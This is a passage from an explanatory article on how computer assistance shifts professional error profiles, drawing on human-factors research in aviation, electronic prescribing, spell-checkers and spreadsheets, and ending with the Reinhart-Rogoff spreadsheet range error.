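# How Computer Assistance Shifts the Kinds of Errors Professionals Make

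## What counts as an error, and what changes when a computer helps

Computer assistance is the use of software or automatic equipment to do part of a professional's work while a person stays responsible for the result. Accountants forecast in spreadsheets, engineers size beams with design software, airline pilots use autopilots, and doctors prescribe through electronic systems that fill in much of the order. These tools remove many small errors of execution. A spreadsheet adds a long column correctly every time, and an autopilot holds altitude more steadily than a tired pilot can. But the tools also make other errors possible. One wrong figure can spoil every total that depends on it, and a misspelled place name can send an aircraft toward the wrong state. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have debated since about 1980 whether computers reduce error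 or largely replace one set of errors with another. To answer that question, researchers have to sort errors by kind before counting them.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The usual classification of errors goes back to two psychologists, Donald Norman and James Reason. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, used the word "slip" for cases in which people do something they did not mean to do. In Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a slip or a lapse is a departure from what the person currently intends, while a mistake is a departure from an appropriate route to the goal. Reason tied slips to observable actions and failures of attention, and lapses to failures of memory, according to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, a comparison of medical definitions.

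A nurse preparing a dose can make a slip, a lapse or a mistake. *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, a study of nurses' own accounts, describes a slip by an experienced nurse who saw "codeine" on the chart but, being busy, gave co-codamol, which the patient had taken until a recent change. The nurse had the right plan but acted out of habit. The study also describes a mistake by a newly qualified nurse who had misunderstood how to spread "when required" doses over 24 hours, so even perfect execution would have produced the wrong treatment. A lapse would be putting a prepared dose aside to answer a call and forgetting to come back to it.

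These categories describe causes, and any of them can produce the same visible event. A patient might receive a double dose because a nurse picked up the wrong strength (slip), forgot having already given the tablet (lapse), or believed the larger dose was correct (mistake). A barcode scanner might catch the wrong strength but do nothing about the false belief. The definition of error also affects the count. The most common medical definition, from the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*, counts both failures of execution and wrong plans as errors. Under this definition, a hospital's total would stay the same if half its slips were replaced by an equal number of mistakes.

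The kinds of error also differ in who notices them. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, sorted incident reports from a US aviation database and found mostly lapses and mistakes, and relatively few slips. Alexander attributes this to pilots correcting their own slips before anything worth reporting happens, because they can see that the result isn't what they wanted. A forgotten action produces no result to look at, and a mistaken plan may appear to be going well. Air traffic control had to step in for most of the lapses and mistakes.

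This explanation is an inference from the rarity of slips in a set of reports that excludes trouble-free flights. The nurses' accounts show the opposite pattern, with sixteen slips and lapses (thirteen of them slips) and five mistakes. The small sample and different method may explain the contrast, but so may the work itself. Pilots can see within seconds that an aircraft has turned the wrong way, whereas a nurse who gives the wrong tablet may see no sign of the error after the patient swallows it.

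### The error profile

An error count therefore leaves out most of what matters. A person's or team's error profile is the distribution of their errors by type, frequency, severity and chance of being caught. The table below uses invented figures for two nurses who each make 40 errors in 10,000 doses. For simplicity, a given type of error is equally severe and equally likely to be caught whichever nurse makes it.

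| Type of error | Harm if nobody catches it (points) | Share caught in time | Nurse A: errors | Nurse A: harm | Nurse B: errors | Nurse B: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 1 | 75% | 28 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Lapse | 2 | 50% | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mistake | 10 | 25% | 4 | 30 | 24 | 180 |
| Total | | | 40 | 45 | 40 | 190 |

The harm in each row is the number of errors, times the share that nobody catches, times the harm each one does. Total harm across all types is H = Σ nᵢ(1 − cᵢ)sᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of errors of type i, cᵢ is the share caught and sᵢ is the severity. Nurse B makes the same number of errors as nurse A but does about four times as much harm.

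The same arithmetic shows how a tool could reduce errors but increase harm. Suppose a new device removes 24 of nurse A's slips but leads to four new mistakes. Nurse A's errors fall by half, from 40 to 20, while harm rises from 45 points to 69. At these invented rates, one mistake does as much harm as thirty slips. If the device led to no new mistakes, harm would fall to 39 points. The formula also treats each error as a separate event, which is a limitation when computers are involved because one wrong setting can reach a hundred patients. In that case, either the count or the severity has to reflect all hundred.

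### Three things a tool can take over

A tool can carry out a step, as an autopilot does when it holds a heading. It can supply information, such as an aircraft's position on a moving map, or recommend a decision, such as a dose or a route. Many products combine these functions, and the line between informing and recommending is partly a design choice. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper on airliner cockpits, gave the example of a captain who must divert to another airport. The computer could show the weather, runways and fuel costs for each candidate, or it could recommend a single "best" one. With a single recommendation, the captain compares less and presumably has less chance of noticing that the computer compared the airports poorly.

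A person still has to set up the tool in every case. Wiener and Curry describe a crew who entered a northern latitude instead of a southern one while preparing an inertial navigation system, which automatically works out position from the aircraft's motion. Neither the crew nor the system detected the error until after takeoff, and because nobody could reset the system in flight, the aircraft had to turn back. A similar slip on a paper chart might have affected one position fix, but here it disabled navigation for the whole flight.

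Someone also has to choose an item from a list, one of the computer's options, or an operating state. Choosing an action that would be right in a different machine state is a mode error. Monitoring means watching the automatic process over time. In another of Wiener and Curry's cases, a device for levelling the aircraft at a set altitude malfunctioned, and the pilots did not notice until they had descended well below that altitude. Checking is narrower, and means judging a particular output before relying on it. It can fail when a person overlooks a problem that the machine did not flag (an omission error) or follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence (a commission error).

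All of these tasks existed before computers. A doctor working on paper also has to choose a drug and check the dose. But more now depends on each task, because a single entry controls many steps that a person would once have done, and might have corrected, one at a time.

### Wiener's claim

Earl Wiener, a professor of management science at the University of Miami who studied airline crews for NASA, summarized the idea: "Digital devices tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors." This is number 19 in a list of maxims known as Wiener's Laws. Aviation Week's *Wiener's Laws* (2013) printed the list after his death, from a copy supplied by his former student Asaf Degani. Some of the laws are jokes, but the research behind number 19 is in Wiener's papers from 1980 onwards.

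The 1980 paper with Curry questioned the assumption that automation can eliminate human error, citing accidents as evidence. One involved a twin-engined Nord 262 with a device that automatically feathers the propeller of a failed engine, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow, so that the crew cannot shut down the wrong engine in the confusion. After a takeoff from Los Angeles in 1979, a broken hose triggered the device on the right engine, which was working. This led the crew to make the error the device was designed to prevent, and they shut down the left engine, which was also working. The aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died.

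Wiener then followed two groups of airline pilots as they moved to a more automated version of the DC-9 (*Human factors in cockpit automation*, 1985). In *Cockpit Automation*, also from 1985, Wiener suggested that reliability might be part of the problem, since it is hard to keep a careful eye on equipment that almost never fails. In a later three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two airlines, the pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on crew errors (Wiener, *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, 1989). Of these papers, Wiener's *Reflections on Human Error* (1989) comes closest to the maxim, suggesting that the pilot's altered role may lead to "fewer, but more critical errors".

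The hedge in that phrase matters because accident reports and pilots' accounts can show that a kind of error happens, but not how often. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, was just as cautious, writing that computer-controlled flight "may invite large blunders" while eliminating the small errors of manual flying. He then reported evidence against the idea. Wiener, Curry and colleagues had compared simulator crews flying an older DC-9-30 with crews flying the computerized MD-88 from the same family of aircraft. They found no statistically significant difference in the severity of the crews' errors, and two independent analyses of severity agreed. A null result from one simulated session cannot rule out rare disasters, which the claim is mostly about, but it is evidence against the idea that automation makes the typical error much worse.

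Devices can also catch large errors. Wiener and Curry credited the ground proximity warning system, which alerts a crew flying too close to the ground, with dramatically reducing crashes into terrain after the US Congress required it in 1974, even though it often gave false alarms.

An episode that Wiener watched from inside a Boeing 767 cockpit shows both effects. The crew was preparing to fly from Atlanta to Miami by way of TEPEE, a navigation point near Tampa. The captain typed TEEPE, a point near Waco, Texas, and the flight computer accepted it. Wiener noted that such computers could reject an entry in the wrong format but generally could not detect a properly formatted entry that made no sense. The two-letter slip was a potentially large error, but the crew noticed it because the map display immediately drew a course bending off to the west. An aircraft with the same computer but no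 map would not have given them that clue.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Wiener's examples mostly concern people operating equipment that works, whereas the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge was more interested in what happens when it stops working. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is chiefly about industrial process plants, begins with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. The designers' own errors then become a major source of operating problems. The designers also leave the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks that they could not work out how to automate, and they may provide little support for those tasks.

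The operator is typically left to monitor the process and to take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation undermines both. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for only about half an hour. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is even harder, because manual skill fades without practice and the operator lacks the running picture of the plant that comes from controlling it. Operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture. Someone responding to a sudden alarm does not have that time. The process is also behaving abnormally by then, so controlling it takes more skill than usual, even though the operator's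 skill has faded.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that unskilled people cannot do the monitoring either, because they would not know what to look for. This was less visible in 1983 because, as Bainbridge observed, automated plants then relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Wrong entries can cause Wiener's large errors on an ordinary day, and Bainbridge's argument adds that faded skill can cause them on the rare day when the machine cannot cope. Bainbridge describes mechanisms, however, and does not compare error rates before and after automation. In one set of experiments that Bainbridge cited, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but performance in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. The effect of help seems to depend on how heavy the person's workload already is. More than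 three decades later, the retired US accident investigator Strauch judged in the tribute *Ironies of Automation* that the problems Bainbridge raised remained unresolved.

### What would refute the claim

Taken literally, Wiener's sentence is almost impossible to refute, because a single accident shows that a device creates an "opportunity" for a large error. A testable version has to compare error rates for the same amount of work. With the tool, small errors of execution should become less frequent, and errors that are more severe or harder to catch should become more frequent.

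Two findings would disprove the claim that computer assistance exchanges one kind of error for another. If slips, lapses and mistakes all fell, and the remaining errors were no more severe and no harder to catch, the tool would simply be an improvement. If the old slips persisted at the same rate, any new errors would add to the total. Either result could be true of one tool and not another, which is a reason to examine spreadsheets, radiotherapy machines and cockpits separately.

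Changes in the mix of errors can mislead. Suppose that a tool cuts nurse A's slips from 28 to 4 and affects nothing else. Mistakes rise from 10% of all errors to 25%, although the nurse makes no more of them than before. A chart of percentages would suggest that the tool had replaced some slips with mistakes, when it had only reduced slips. Changes in detection can also mislead. A computer that logs every action may reveal errors that paper records missed, and a neat, plausible printout may hide errors that a colleague would have spotted in handwriting.

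## Typing, copying and prescribing: the slips that go and the selection errors that come

When a person types a word or a drug order, the software checks whether the entry is valid. A word processor looks for the word in its dictionary, and a prescribing system requires a drug from its catalogue with a dose, route and frequency. If the entry fails, the program flags it, blocks it or offers a list of valid alternatives, from which the person picks one. Whatever gets through is a real word or a complete order, but the program cannot check whether it is the one the person meant, because it has no information about that.

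Some of the errors that get through could also happen by hand. A student might type "begging" for "beginning", for example, and a spellchecker would miss it because "begging" is a word. Other errors come from the correction process. Someone who picks a valid but wrong item from a list makes a selection error, which is rare on paper because there is usually no list to pick from.

Well-formed errors also tend to be harder to see. A reader who sees "recieve" knows at once that it is wrong and what the writer meant, but "fanatic" looks fine until the reader notices that the sentence makes no sense. A pharmacist who cannot read a handwritten dose will probably call the doctor, but has no such reason to call about a clear, complete order for the wrong strength. The captain's TEEPE and the order behind a 39-fold antibiotic overdose at a US hospital were both well-formed errors.

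A spell-checker can lead a writer to replace a typing slip with the wrong word. A Macmillan writing guide describes a student who typed "fantic" for "frantic" and found that the checker's first suggestion was "fanatic". The simplest checkers, according to *Spellcheckers*, list dictionary words that differ from the typed string by one letter, in no particular order. This works well for typing slips, because the great majority of mistyped words contain only one wrong letter. But "frantic" and "fanatic" are each one added letter away from "fantic", so such a checker has no basis for preferring the right one. Later checkers use the neighbouring words to rank their suggestions, which should make this error less common.

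### Student writing since 1917

The longest series of figures on writing errors comes from American college students. For *Mistakes Are a Fact of Life* (2008), Lunsford and Lunsford had volunteers count some 40 kinds of formal error in a 2006 sample of 877 essays by first-year students, then compared the results with samples from 1917, 1930 and 1986. In the 1986 sample almost all the students wrote by hand, while in the 2006 sample almost all used a word processor.

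| Sample | Average length (words) | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 162 | 2.11 |
| 1930 | 231 | 2.24 |
| 1986 | 422 | 2.26 (spelling left out) |
| 2006 | 1,038 | 2.45 (2.30 with spelling left out) |

The overall error rate barely changed over nine decades, but the mix of errors shifted. Spelling errors were the most common kind in 1986 but ranked fifth in 2006, at 6.5% of the total. By then "wrong word" errors were the most common, at 13.7%, and they seem to have simply replaced spelling errors.

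But the total looks flat partly because the 1986 rate leaves out spelling errors, which were numerous enough to get a study of their own. Lunsford and Lunsford write that they outnumbered all others by three to one. If that means three times as many as the next most common error, which occurred 3,299 times in 3,000 papers, there were about 9,900 misspellings. Adding them brings the 1986 rate to roughly 3.0 errors per 100 words, so the total had fallen by 2006. On the same assumption, misspellings fell from about 0.8 to 0.16 per 100 words, a drop nearly four times as large as the rise in wrong words, from 0.18 to 0.34.

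It is also unclear how many of the new wrong words came from computers. Lunsford and Lunsford blamed many of them on spell-checker suggestions, and others on the thesaurus ("artistic" for "aesthetic"), words that sound alike, or poor proofreading. They worked from finished papers and did not watch anyone type. The assignments had also changed, from mostly personal stories in the 1986 sample to mostly arguments and research reports in 2006. The 2006 papers were two and a half times as long and probably called for less familiar vocabulary. The 2006 sample also included multilingual students, whom the earlier study had tried to exclude, and its coders counted some wrong prepositions as wrong words. Because the writers were students, the figures are weak evidence of how often lawyers or journalists make these errors.

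Word processors also introduced some copying errors. The researchers found broken sentences that seemed to come from students pasting a passage into a new place or not deleting enough of a sentence. Some stray capitals apparently came from Microsoft Word, which capitalized the word after an abbreviation's full stop.

In 2006 teachers marked 54% of the spelling errors and 48% of the wrong words. The gap is small but fits the idea that wrong words are harder to see. Marking is only a loose guide to what teachers noticed, though, because they also choose what to mark and tended to pick out errors that confused the meaning.

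### Proofreading with the checker on

An experiment can separate the effect of the software from changes in what people write. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, asked 33 undergraduates to proofread a one-page business letter. About half used Microsoft Word with its spelling and grammar checkers on, and the rest worked without them. Without the checkers, students with high verbal scores on the SAT, the US college admission test, made 5 errors on average and those with lower scores made 12.3. With the checkers, the averages were 16 and 17, so the stronger students lost nearly all of their advantage.

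A larger version with 65 undergraduate and graduate students explains why. The letter contained real errors that Word flagged, correct phrases that Word flagged as errors, and real errors that Word missed. The checker helped with the errors it flagged correctly, and helped weaker students most. But both weaker and strong students changed correct text when Word wrongly flagged it. Of the errors Word missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", strong students left about twice as many uncorrected with the checker on as with it off.

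These results support the idea that a checker can make the remaining errors harder to catch, since people seem to search less carefully in text without coloured lines. They do not show that checkers make ordinary documents worse, because the researchers planted equal numbers of the three kinds of item, while everyday typing presumably contains far more plain misspellings than traps. The undergraduate averages also come from only about eight students per group.

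### What electronic prescribing removes

A wrong word in an essay is usually just embarrassing, but in a drug order it can injure someone. Largely to prevent such injuries, hospitals introduced computerized physician order entry, in which doctors enter orders on a computer instead of writing them on a chart. An electronic order is legible, reaches the pharmacy at once, and can trigger a warning about a drug interaction.

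*Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) cites earlier studies that reported reductions in medication errors of between 17% and 81% with computer ordering. Most of these studies counted potential errors, and few measured injuries. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a 2014 meta-analysis, pooled 16 hospital studies and found 54% fewer medication errors with computer ordering than with paper. Thirteen of the 16 compared a period before computer ordering with one after it, so other changes in the hospitals may account for part of the difference.

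### Koppel's 22 risks

Koppel, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, looked for errors that such averages could hide. Between 2002 and 2004 his team studied a 750-bed teaching hospital that had used a widely sold ordering system since 1997. They interviewed doctors, nurses, pharmacists and managers, held five focus groups with junior doctors, and followed staff on the wards. They then surveyed the junior doctors who regularly ordered drugs, and 261 of them, close to 90%, replied.

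The team identified 22 ways the system made prescribing errors more likely. Ten arose from information scattered across screens and separate computer systems, and twelve from program rules that did not fit the way staff worked.

For example, the ordering screen listed drugs in the units that the pharmacy stocked, which reflected purchasing decisions. The pharmacy might stock 10 mg tablets of a drug whose usual dose was 20 or 30 mg, and some doctors took the 10 mg on the screen for the usual or smallest effective dose. In Reason's terms this is a mistake rather than a slip, because the doctors ordered the dose they intended.

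Picking the wrong patient was a true selection error. The system listed patients alphabetically, in small type, instead of by ward or medical team, and many later screens did not show the patient's name. A doctor could also use a terminal where a colleague was still logged in and order drugs for the colleague's patient.

Other errors involved timing or a missed step, and the orders would still have passed a check for completeness. Starting a new dose and cancelling the old one were separate tasks, so a patient could receive both. A doctor who wanted a test at 7 a.m. might order it for "tomorrow" after midnight, which would schedule it a day late.

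| What junior doctors reported over three months | At least once | A few times a week or more |
|---|---|---|
| Used the screen to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug | 73% | 38% |
| Cancelled a drug hours late because of scattered displays | 51% | 22% |
| Saw an unintended gap in antibiotic treatment | 83% | 40% |
| Had trouble telling which patient they were ordering for | 55% | 23% |
| Were unsure of a patient's drugs because of multiple displays | 72% | 46% |
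| Had difficulty specifying a drug or ordering an unlisted one | 92% | 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, three quarters of the staff observed each risk, and the risks arose weekly or more often. The survey supports a weaker claim, that at least half the doctors were familiar with each risk and between a fifth and just over half, depending on the risk, encountered it regularly.

### The objections to Koppel

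The study drew immediate criticism, mostly about how far its results apply elsewhere. AHRQ, the US health research agency that had funded the work, published its director Carolyn Clancy's view that one hospital's experience with one product might not be easily applied to the whole industry. Critics also traced the system's design to the late 1960s, and the hospital stopped using it in 2004. Koppel and colleagues had already written that the system had held as much as 60% of the market and that they had no reason to think it worse than its rivals.

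A more basic limitation is that the team did not compare the computer with paper. They acknowledge that many of these errors also existed on paper, that the survey recorded risks and not injuries, and that pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. A doctor who looks up a dose on the wrong screen may still order the right amount. The study is good evidence that these errors happen and of how they arise, but it cannot show whether the hospital's doctors made more errors than they would have on paper.

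Error reports also do not show whether ordering systems increase the total number of errors. Amato and colleagues (2017) reviewed 2,522 reports of errors in ordering medicines and classed 51.9% as related to the ordering system. A large share does not mean that the total has risen, and the share depends on what staff choose to report. The review counted errors as "related" if the system helped to cause them or if a better system might have prevented them. It placed only about 13% of the related errors in the first group.

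### Counting errors by type

Studies that sort errors by type before and after the change give better evidence. For *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012) had pharmacists review the drug charts for 3,291 admissions to two Sydney hospitals that were installing different products. They separated procedural errors, such as unclear or incomplete orders, from clinical errors, such as the wrong drug or dose. They also identified system-related errors, which the software's design had contributed to. The table gives errors per admission on the wards that went electronic, including system-related errors.

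| Type of error | Hospital A: paper | Hospital A: computer | Hospital B: paper | Hospital B: computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 4.89 | 0.48 | 2.66 | 0.17 |
| All clinical | 1.36 | 1.65 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Wrong strength | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Wrong route | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Wrong timing | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

Procedural errors almost disappeared at both hospitals. Clinical errors rose somewhat, though the rise was statistically significant on only one of the three wards. System-related errors made up 34.8% of the errors that remained, and without them the clinical error rate would have fallen.

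Wrong-strength errors fell sharply at hospital A and rose fourfold at hospital B, while wrong-route errors rose at A and fell at B. Both hospitals had given up paper, so the most likely explanation is the design of each product. A small design choice could also lead to timing errors. Hospital B's system scheduled a morning dose of the diabetes drug metformin for 8:00 unless the doctor changed it. Patients should take metformin with food, and breakfast was at 7:00, so a doctor who left the default time in place made an error. Hospital A's system added "after food" to the order and set the time to match breakfast.

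The severity results count against Wiener's claim that small errors give way to large ones. Serious errors fell by 44% on the electronic wards, compared with a non-significant 17% on the paper control wards. About two-thirds of the fall came from procedural errors, so an unclear or incomplete order could be a serious error. Only 11 of the 358 system-related errors were serious. The study's weaknesses include the lack of random assignment of wards and the absence of a control ward at hospital B.

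In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced the software to groups of wards at an Australian children's hospital in random order, so that wards still using paper provided a comparison. During the first 70 days the overall rate of clinical errors did not change, but errors with the potential to cause harm requiring treatment rose by 62%. A year later, errors were 36% below the paper rate. Wrong-route and wrong-frequency errors had each fallen by more than half, but duplicate drug orders were still 48% more common than on paper. By then every ward had the software, so the one-year figures are only a before-and-after comparison.

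The improvement at one year was mostly in milder errors. Errors that could cause harm requiring treatment were back to about the paper rate, but not clearly below it. The records showed that staff caught 9.3% of errors on paper and 17.3% after a year of electronic prescribing. This increase may only mean that electronic records preserve more evidence of corrections, but it gives no sign that computer errors are harder to catch.

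The best evidence on what happens as staff gain experience comes from the same hospital. In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) counted errors that the software had helped to cause and that had at least moderate potential for harm. They found 1.49 per 100 orders just after the change, 0.87 a year later and 1.11 after four years. The four-year rate was not significantly different from the first. Practice with the system may have helped for a time, but it did not eliminate these errors.

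The more serious the error, the more often software contributed to it. Across the three periods, it played a part in 27% of the errors that Raban and colleagues rated moderate, 62% of the major ones and 17 of the 21 that could have killed a child. This seems to support Wiener's claim, but the 2022 trial found that potentially fatal errors made up about 0.5% of clinical errors on the new system and 0.4% on paper. The new system seems to have replaced one set of dangerous errors with another of about the same size. The counts are very small, though, with only six potentially fatal errors in the paper period.

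Selection errors are common, but they are only some of the new errors. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, 18 of 23 prescribers described picking the wrong item from a drop-down list. At the children's hospital, however, the most frequent source of computer-related errors was the new way of working that the system required. Doctors trying to order drugs for a child to take home sometimes created orders for the ward by accident. Others missed a colleague's recent change because they did not refresh the screen.

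Some of these errors are easy to prevent through better design. Westbrook and colleagues suggested in 2012 that small changes, such as putting the most frequently used option at the top of a menu, would prevent a high proportion of the errors they found. Pharmacists at the children's hospital re-entered the faulty orders in a test copy of the system five years after it was introduced, and the software had a safeguard against about a third of them.

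## Spreadsheets: errors that pass down a chain of calculation

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, some holding numbers and others holding formulas that calculate from them. A shop manager might enter a price in one cell and the number sold in another. A third cell multiplies the two, a fourth subtracts costs, and a fifth adds up the profits for the year. If the price changes, the program recalculates everything that depends on it without arithmetic slips. Someone working on paper would have to redo each calculation and could make a mistake in any of them.

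But if the manager types a price of 15 instead of 51, the revenue, the profit and the annual total will all be wrong, even though the program does the arithmetic perfectly. This spread of one wrong value into later results that depend on it is called propagation. Raymond Panko, a University of Hawaii researcher who has collected evidence on spreadsheet errors for decades, wrote in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) that a misspelled word only occasionally does real damage to a document, but an error almost anywhere in a spreadsheet makes the final figure wrong.

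These errors also tend to give no warning, since a faulty spreadsheet usually just displays a number, whereas a faulty program often crashes. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, suggested that this is why spreadsheet users never learned to test their work as thoroughly as programmers do.

### The chance of at least one error

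Researchers usually report a cell error rate, which is the share of cells in which someone made an original error. Cells that are wrong only because they depend on another wrong cell do not count. If the cell error rate is p, the chance that any one cell is right is 1 − p. If a result depends on n cells, and an error in one cell makes an error in another no more or less likely, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

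P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of cells contain errors, a result that depends on 25 cells has about a 40% chance of containing an error, and one that depends on 50 cells has about a 64% chance.

| Cells the result depends on | Error rate 0.5% | Error rate 2% | Error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 25 | 12% | 40% | 72% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 92% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% | 99% |

These figures are higher than most people expect. Panko (2008) reports in *Thinking is Bad* that many people who hear that 5% of formulas are wrong guess that a whole spreadsheet has only a 15% or 20% chance of containing an error. (The formula in that paper leaves out the "1 −", but the table below it is correct.) To keep the chance of error to one in ten for a result that depends on 1,000 cells, people would have to get about 9,999 of every 10,000 cells right.

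Laboratory results are roughly in line with the formula. Panko's 2000 review pooled experiments in which about 1,000 people built 1,170 spreadsheets from word problems with known answers. Most of the spreadsheets had 25 to 50 cells, and 51% contained at least one error. For spreadsheets of that size, the formula gives 40% to 64% at a 2% error rate.

The match is weaker than it looks. The share of faulty spreadsheets ranged from 24% to 86% across the experiments, and the average error rate may be higher than 2%. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, put the average at 3.9% for 967 people working alone in 14 experiments. At that rate, the formula predicts errors in 63% to 86% of such spreadsheets, well above 51%. However, the 51% includes spreadsheets built by teams, who generally made fewer errors, so it is not strictly comparable with this prediction.

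Part of the gap probably comes from assuming that errors are independent. In practice they cluster, because someone who misunderstands depreciation will get several cells wrong, while a careful colleague may get none wrong. Suppose that half of all developers make errors in 4% of cells and the other half never make any. The average rate is still 2%, but only 44% of 50-cell spreadsheets would contain an error, instead of 64%.

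Audits of working spreadsheets also suggest that errors cluster. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, examined 25 spreadsheets from five organizations and checked every suspected error with the person who built the file. They confirmed 117 errors in 16 of the spreadsheets and none in the other nine, which included all five from one small consulting firm. The files averaged 15 worksheets each, so errors spread evenly at a rate of 2% would have left almost none clean. The auditors may have missed some errors, but probably not enough to explain nine clean files.

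Copying is another reason why errors are not independent. Users often write a formula once and copy it across a row, so one wrong formula can produce many wrong cells. In a separate audit of 50 working spreadsheets, Powell, Baker and Lawson (*An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, 2008) found errors in about 1.8% of formula cells. The 4,855 wrong cells came from only 483 errors, or about ten cells per error. For this reason Panko counts only original formulas, not copies, in n. The median spreadsheet in the audit had 1,294 formulas, of which only 100 to 200 were original. Even so, 47 of the 50 spreadsheets contained at least one error.

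Other published rates for working spreadsheets are less reliable. Panko's summary of field audits gave an average cell error rate of 5.2%. In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) found that most of that sample came from a firm that had counted auditors' queries about first drafts rather than errors in finished files.

### Which errors survive

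In 1996 Panko and Richard Halverson divided the errors that produce wrong numbers into three types. A mechanical error is a typing slip or a formula that points to the wrong cell. A logic error is a wrong formula, written because the developer either chose the wrong method or expressed the right one incorrectly. An omission is something missing from the model, such as a cost. Panko and Halverson put risky habits in a separate group. For example, typing a tax rate directly into a formula gives the right answer until the rate changes.

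*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) replaced these types with Norman and Reason's slips, lapses and mistakes. The old "mechanical" type had combined slips of the hand with failures of memory. In 82 student spreadsheets, 41% of errors were mechanical, which the new scheme split into slips (19% of all errors) and lapses (22%). Many of the lapses came from students losing track of a series of costs in the instructions. Omissions also turned out to be only one way a whole model could be wrong.

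Both schemes classify errors by cause, which may not be clear from the finished spreadsheet. When three students in one experiment added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them, one researcher called it a logic error and the other a mechanical one. Powell and colleagues therefore sorted errors by what an auditor can see, such as a formula that refers to the wrong cell.

The types of error still matter because people catch some much more often than others. Panko and Halverson drew on a 1984 study by Allwood, who recorded which errors students made while solving mathematical problems and which ones they noticed. The table compares Allwood's results with Panko's rough summary of spreadsheet studies.

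| Type of error | Share that Allwood's students caught as they worked | Share that people catch in spreadsheets (Panko's summary) |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in carrying out a step | 83% | 85–99% |
| Wrong method or formula | 48% | 40–60% |
| Error in higher-level mathematics | 25% | – |
| Skipped step, or a fault in the whole model | 0% | about 0% |

In Allwood's study, execution errors, such as doing a sum wrongly, made up six in ten of the errors students made. The students caught most of these, so a spreadsheet that prevented every execution error would have removed only 29% of the errors left in the final answers. Skipped steps made up just 9% of the errors made but also 29% of those left, because the students caught none of them.

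Inspection experiments mostly confirm that people miss many spreadsheet errors. In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 students working alone found 63% of the eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so Aurigemma and Panko used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors that other students had made naturally. Inspectors found 69% of the execution errors but only 48% of the planning errors (mistakes, in Reason's terms), which made up 84% of the total.

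The pattern has exceptions. Aurigemma and Panko also describe an experiment by Warren Anderson, in which 65 people with an average of almost seven years' experience looked for 15 planted errors. About 58% noticed a formula that omitted a variable, but only 32% noticed a typing error in the data, and 15% noticed a number that the program had stored as text. Formula errors may be easier to spot because they differ from the formulas around them, while a wrong number in a column of data looks like any other number.

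Omissions usually survive because an inspector can't see them in the spreadsheet and has to know what should be there. A logic error leaves a formula to inspect, but the formula gives a plausible number, and a developer who misunderstood the problem will probably check it with the same misunderstanding. Errors can also survive after someone notices them. Panko and Halverson watched teams at work and found that for some errors, a member who pointed out the problem was often ignored. They called these Cassandra errors.

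Developers are also too confident. In one experiment that Panko describes, the median developer estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of the developers had made one.

Checking software, like people, tends to miss omissions. Nixon and O'Hara (2001) found that spreadsheet auditing tools did reasonably well on every type of error except these. On Aurigemma and Panko's set of natural errors, two tools produced only five useful flags in 970 opportunities. In Powell and colleagues' audit of 50 spreadsheets, by contrast, software led the auditors to about four-fifths of the errors they found. But the auditors could not ask the developers what the spreadsheets were for, so they probably missed many planning errors.

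### The range that left out five countries

The best-known spreadsheet error is in *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The paper compared economic growth in 20 advanced economies at different levels of government debt. Its most striking result was average growth of −0.1% a year from 1946 to 2009 when debt was above 90% of GDP, compared with about 3% to 4% when debt was lower.

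Reinhart and Rogoff began with each country's growth and debt for each year, and sorted the years into four debt categories. They then calculated each country's average growth in each category, which gave a summary table with one row per country and one column per category. A formula at the foot of each column averaged the countries. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, discovered that these formulas covered only rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, and so left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

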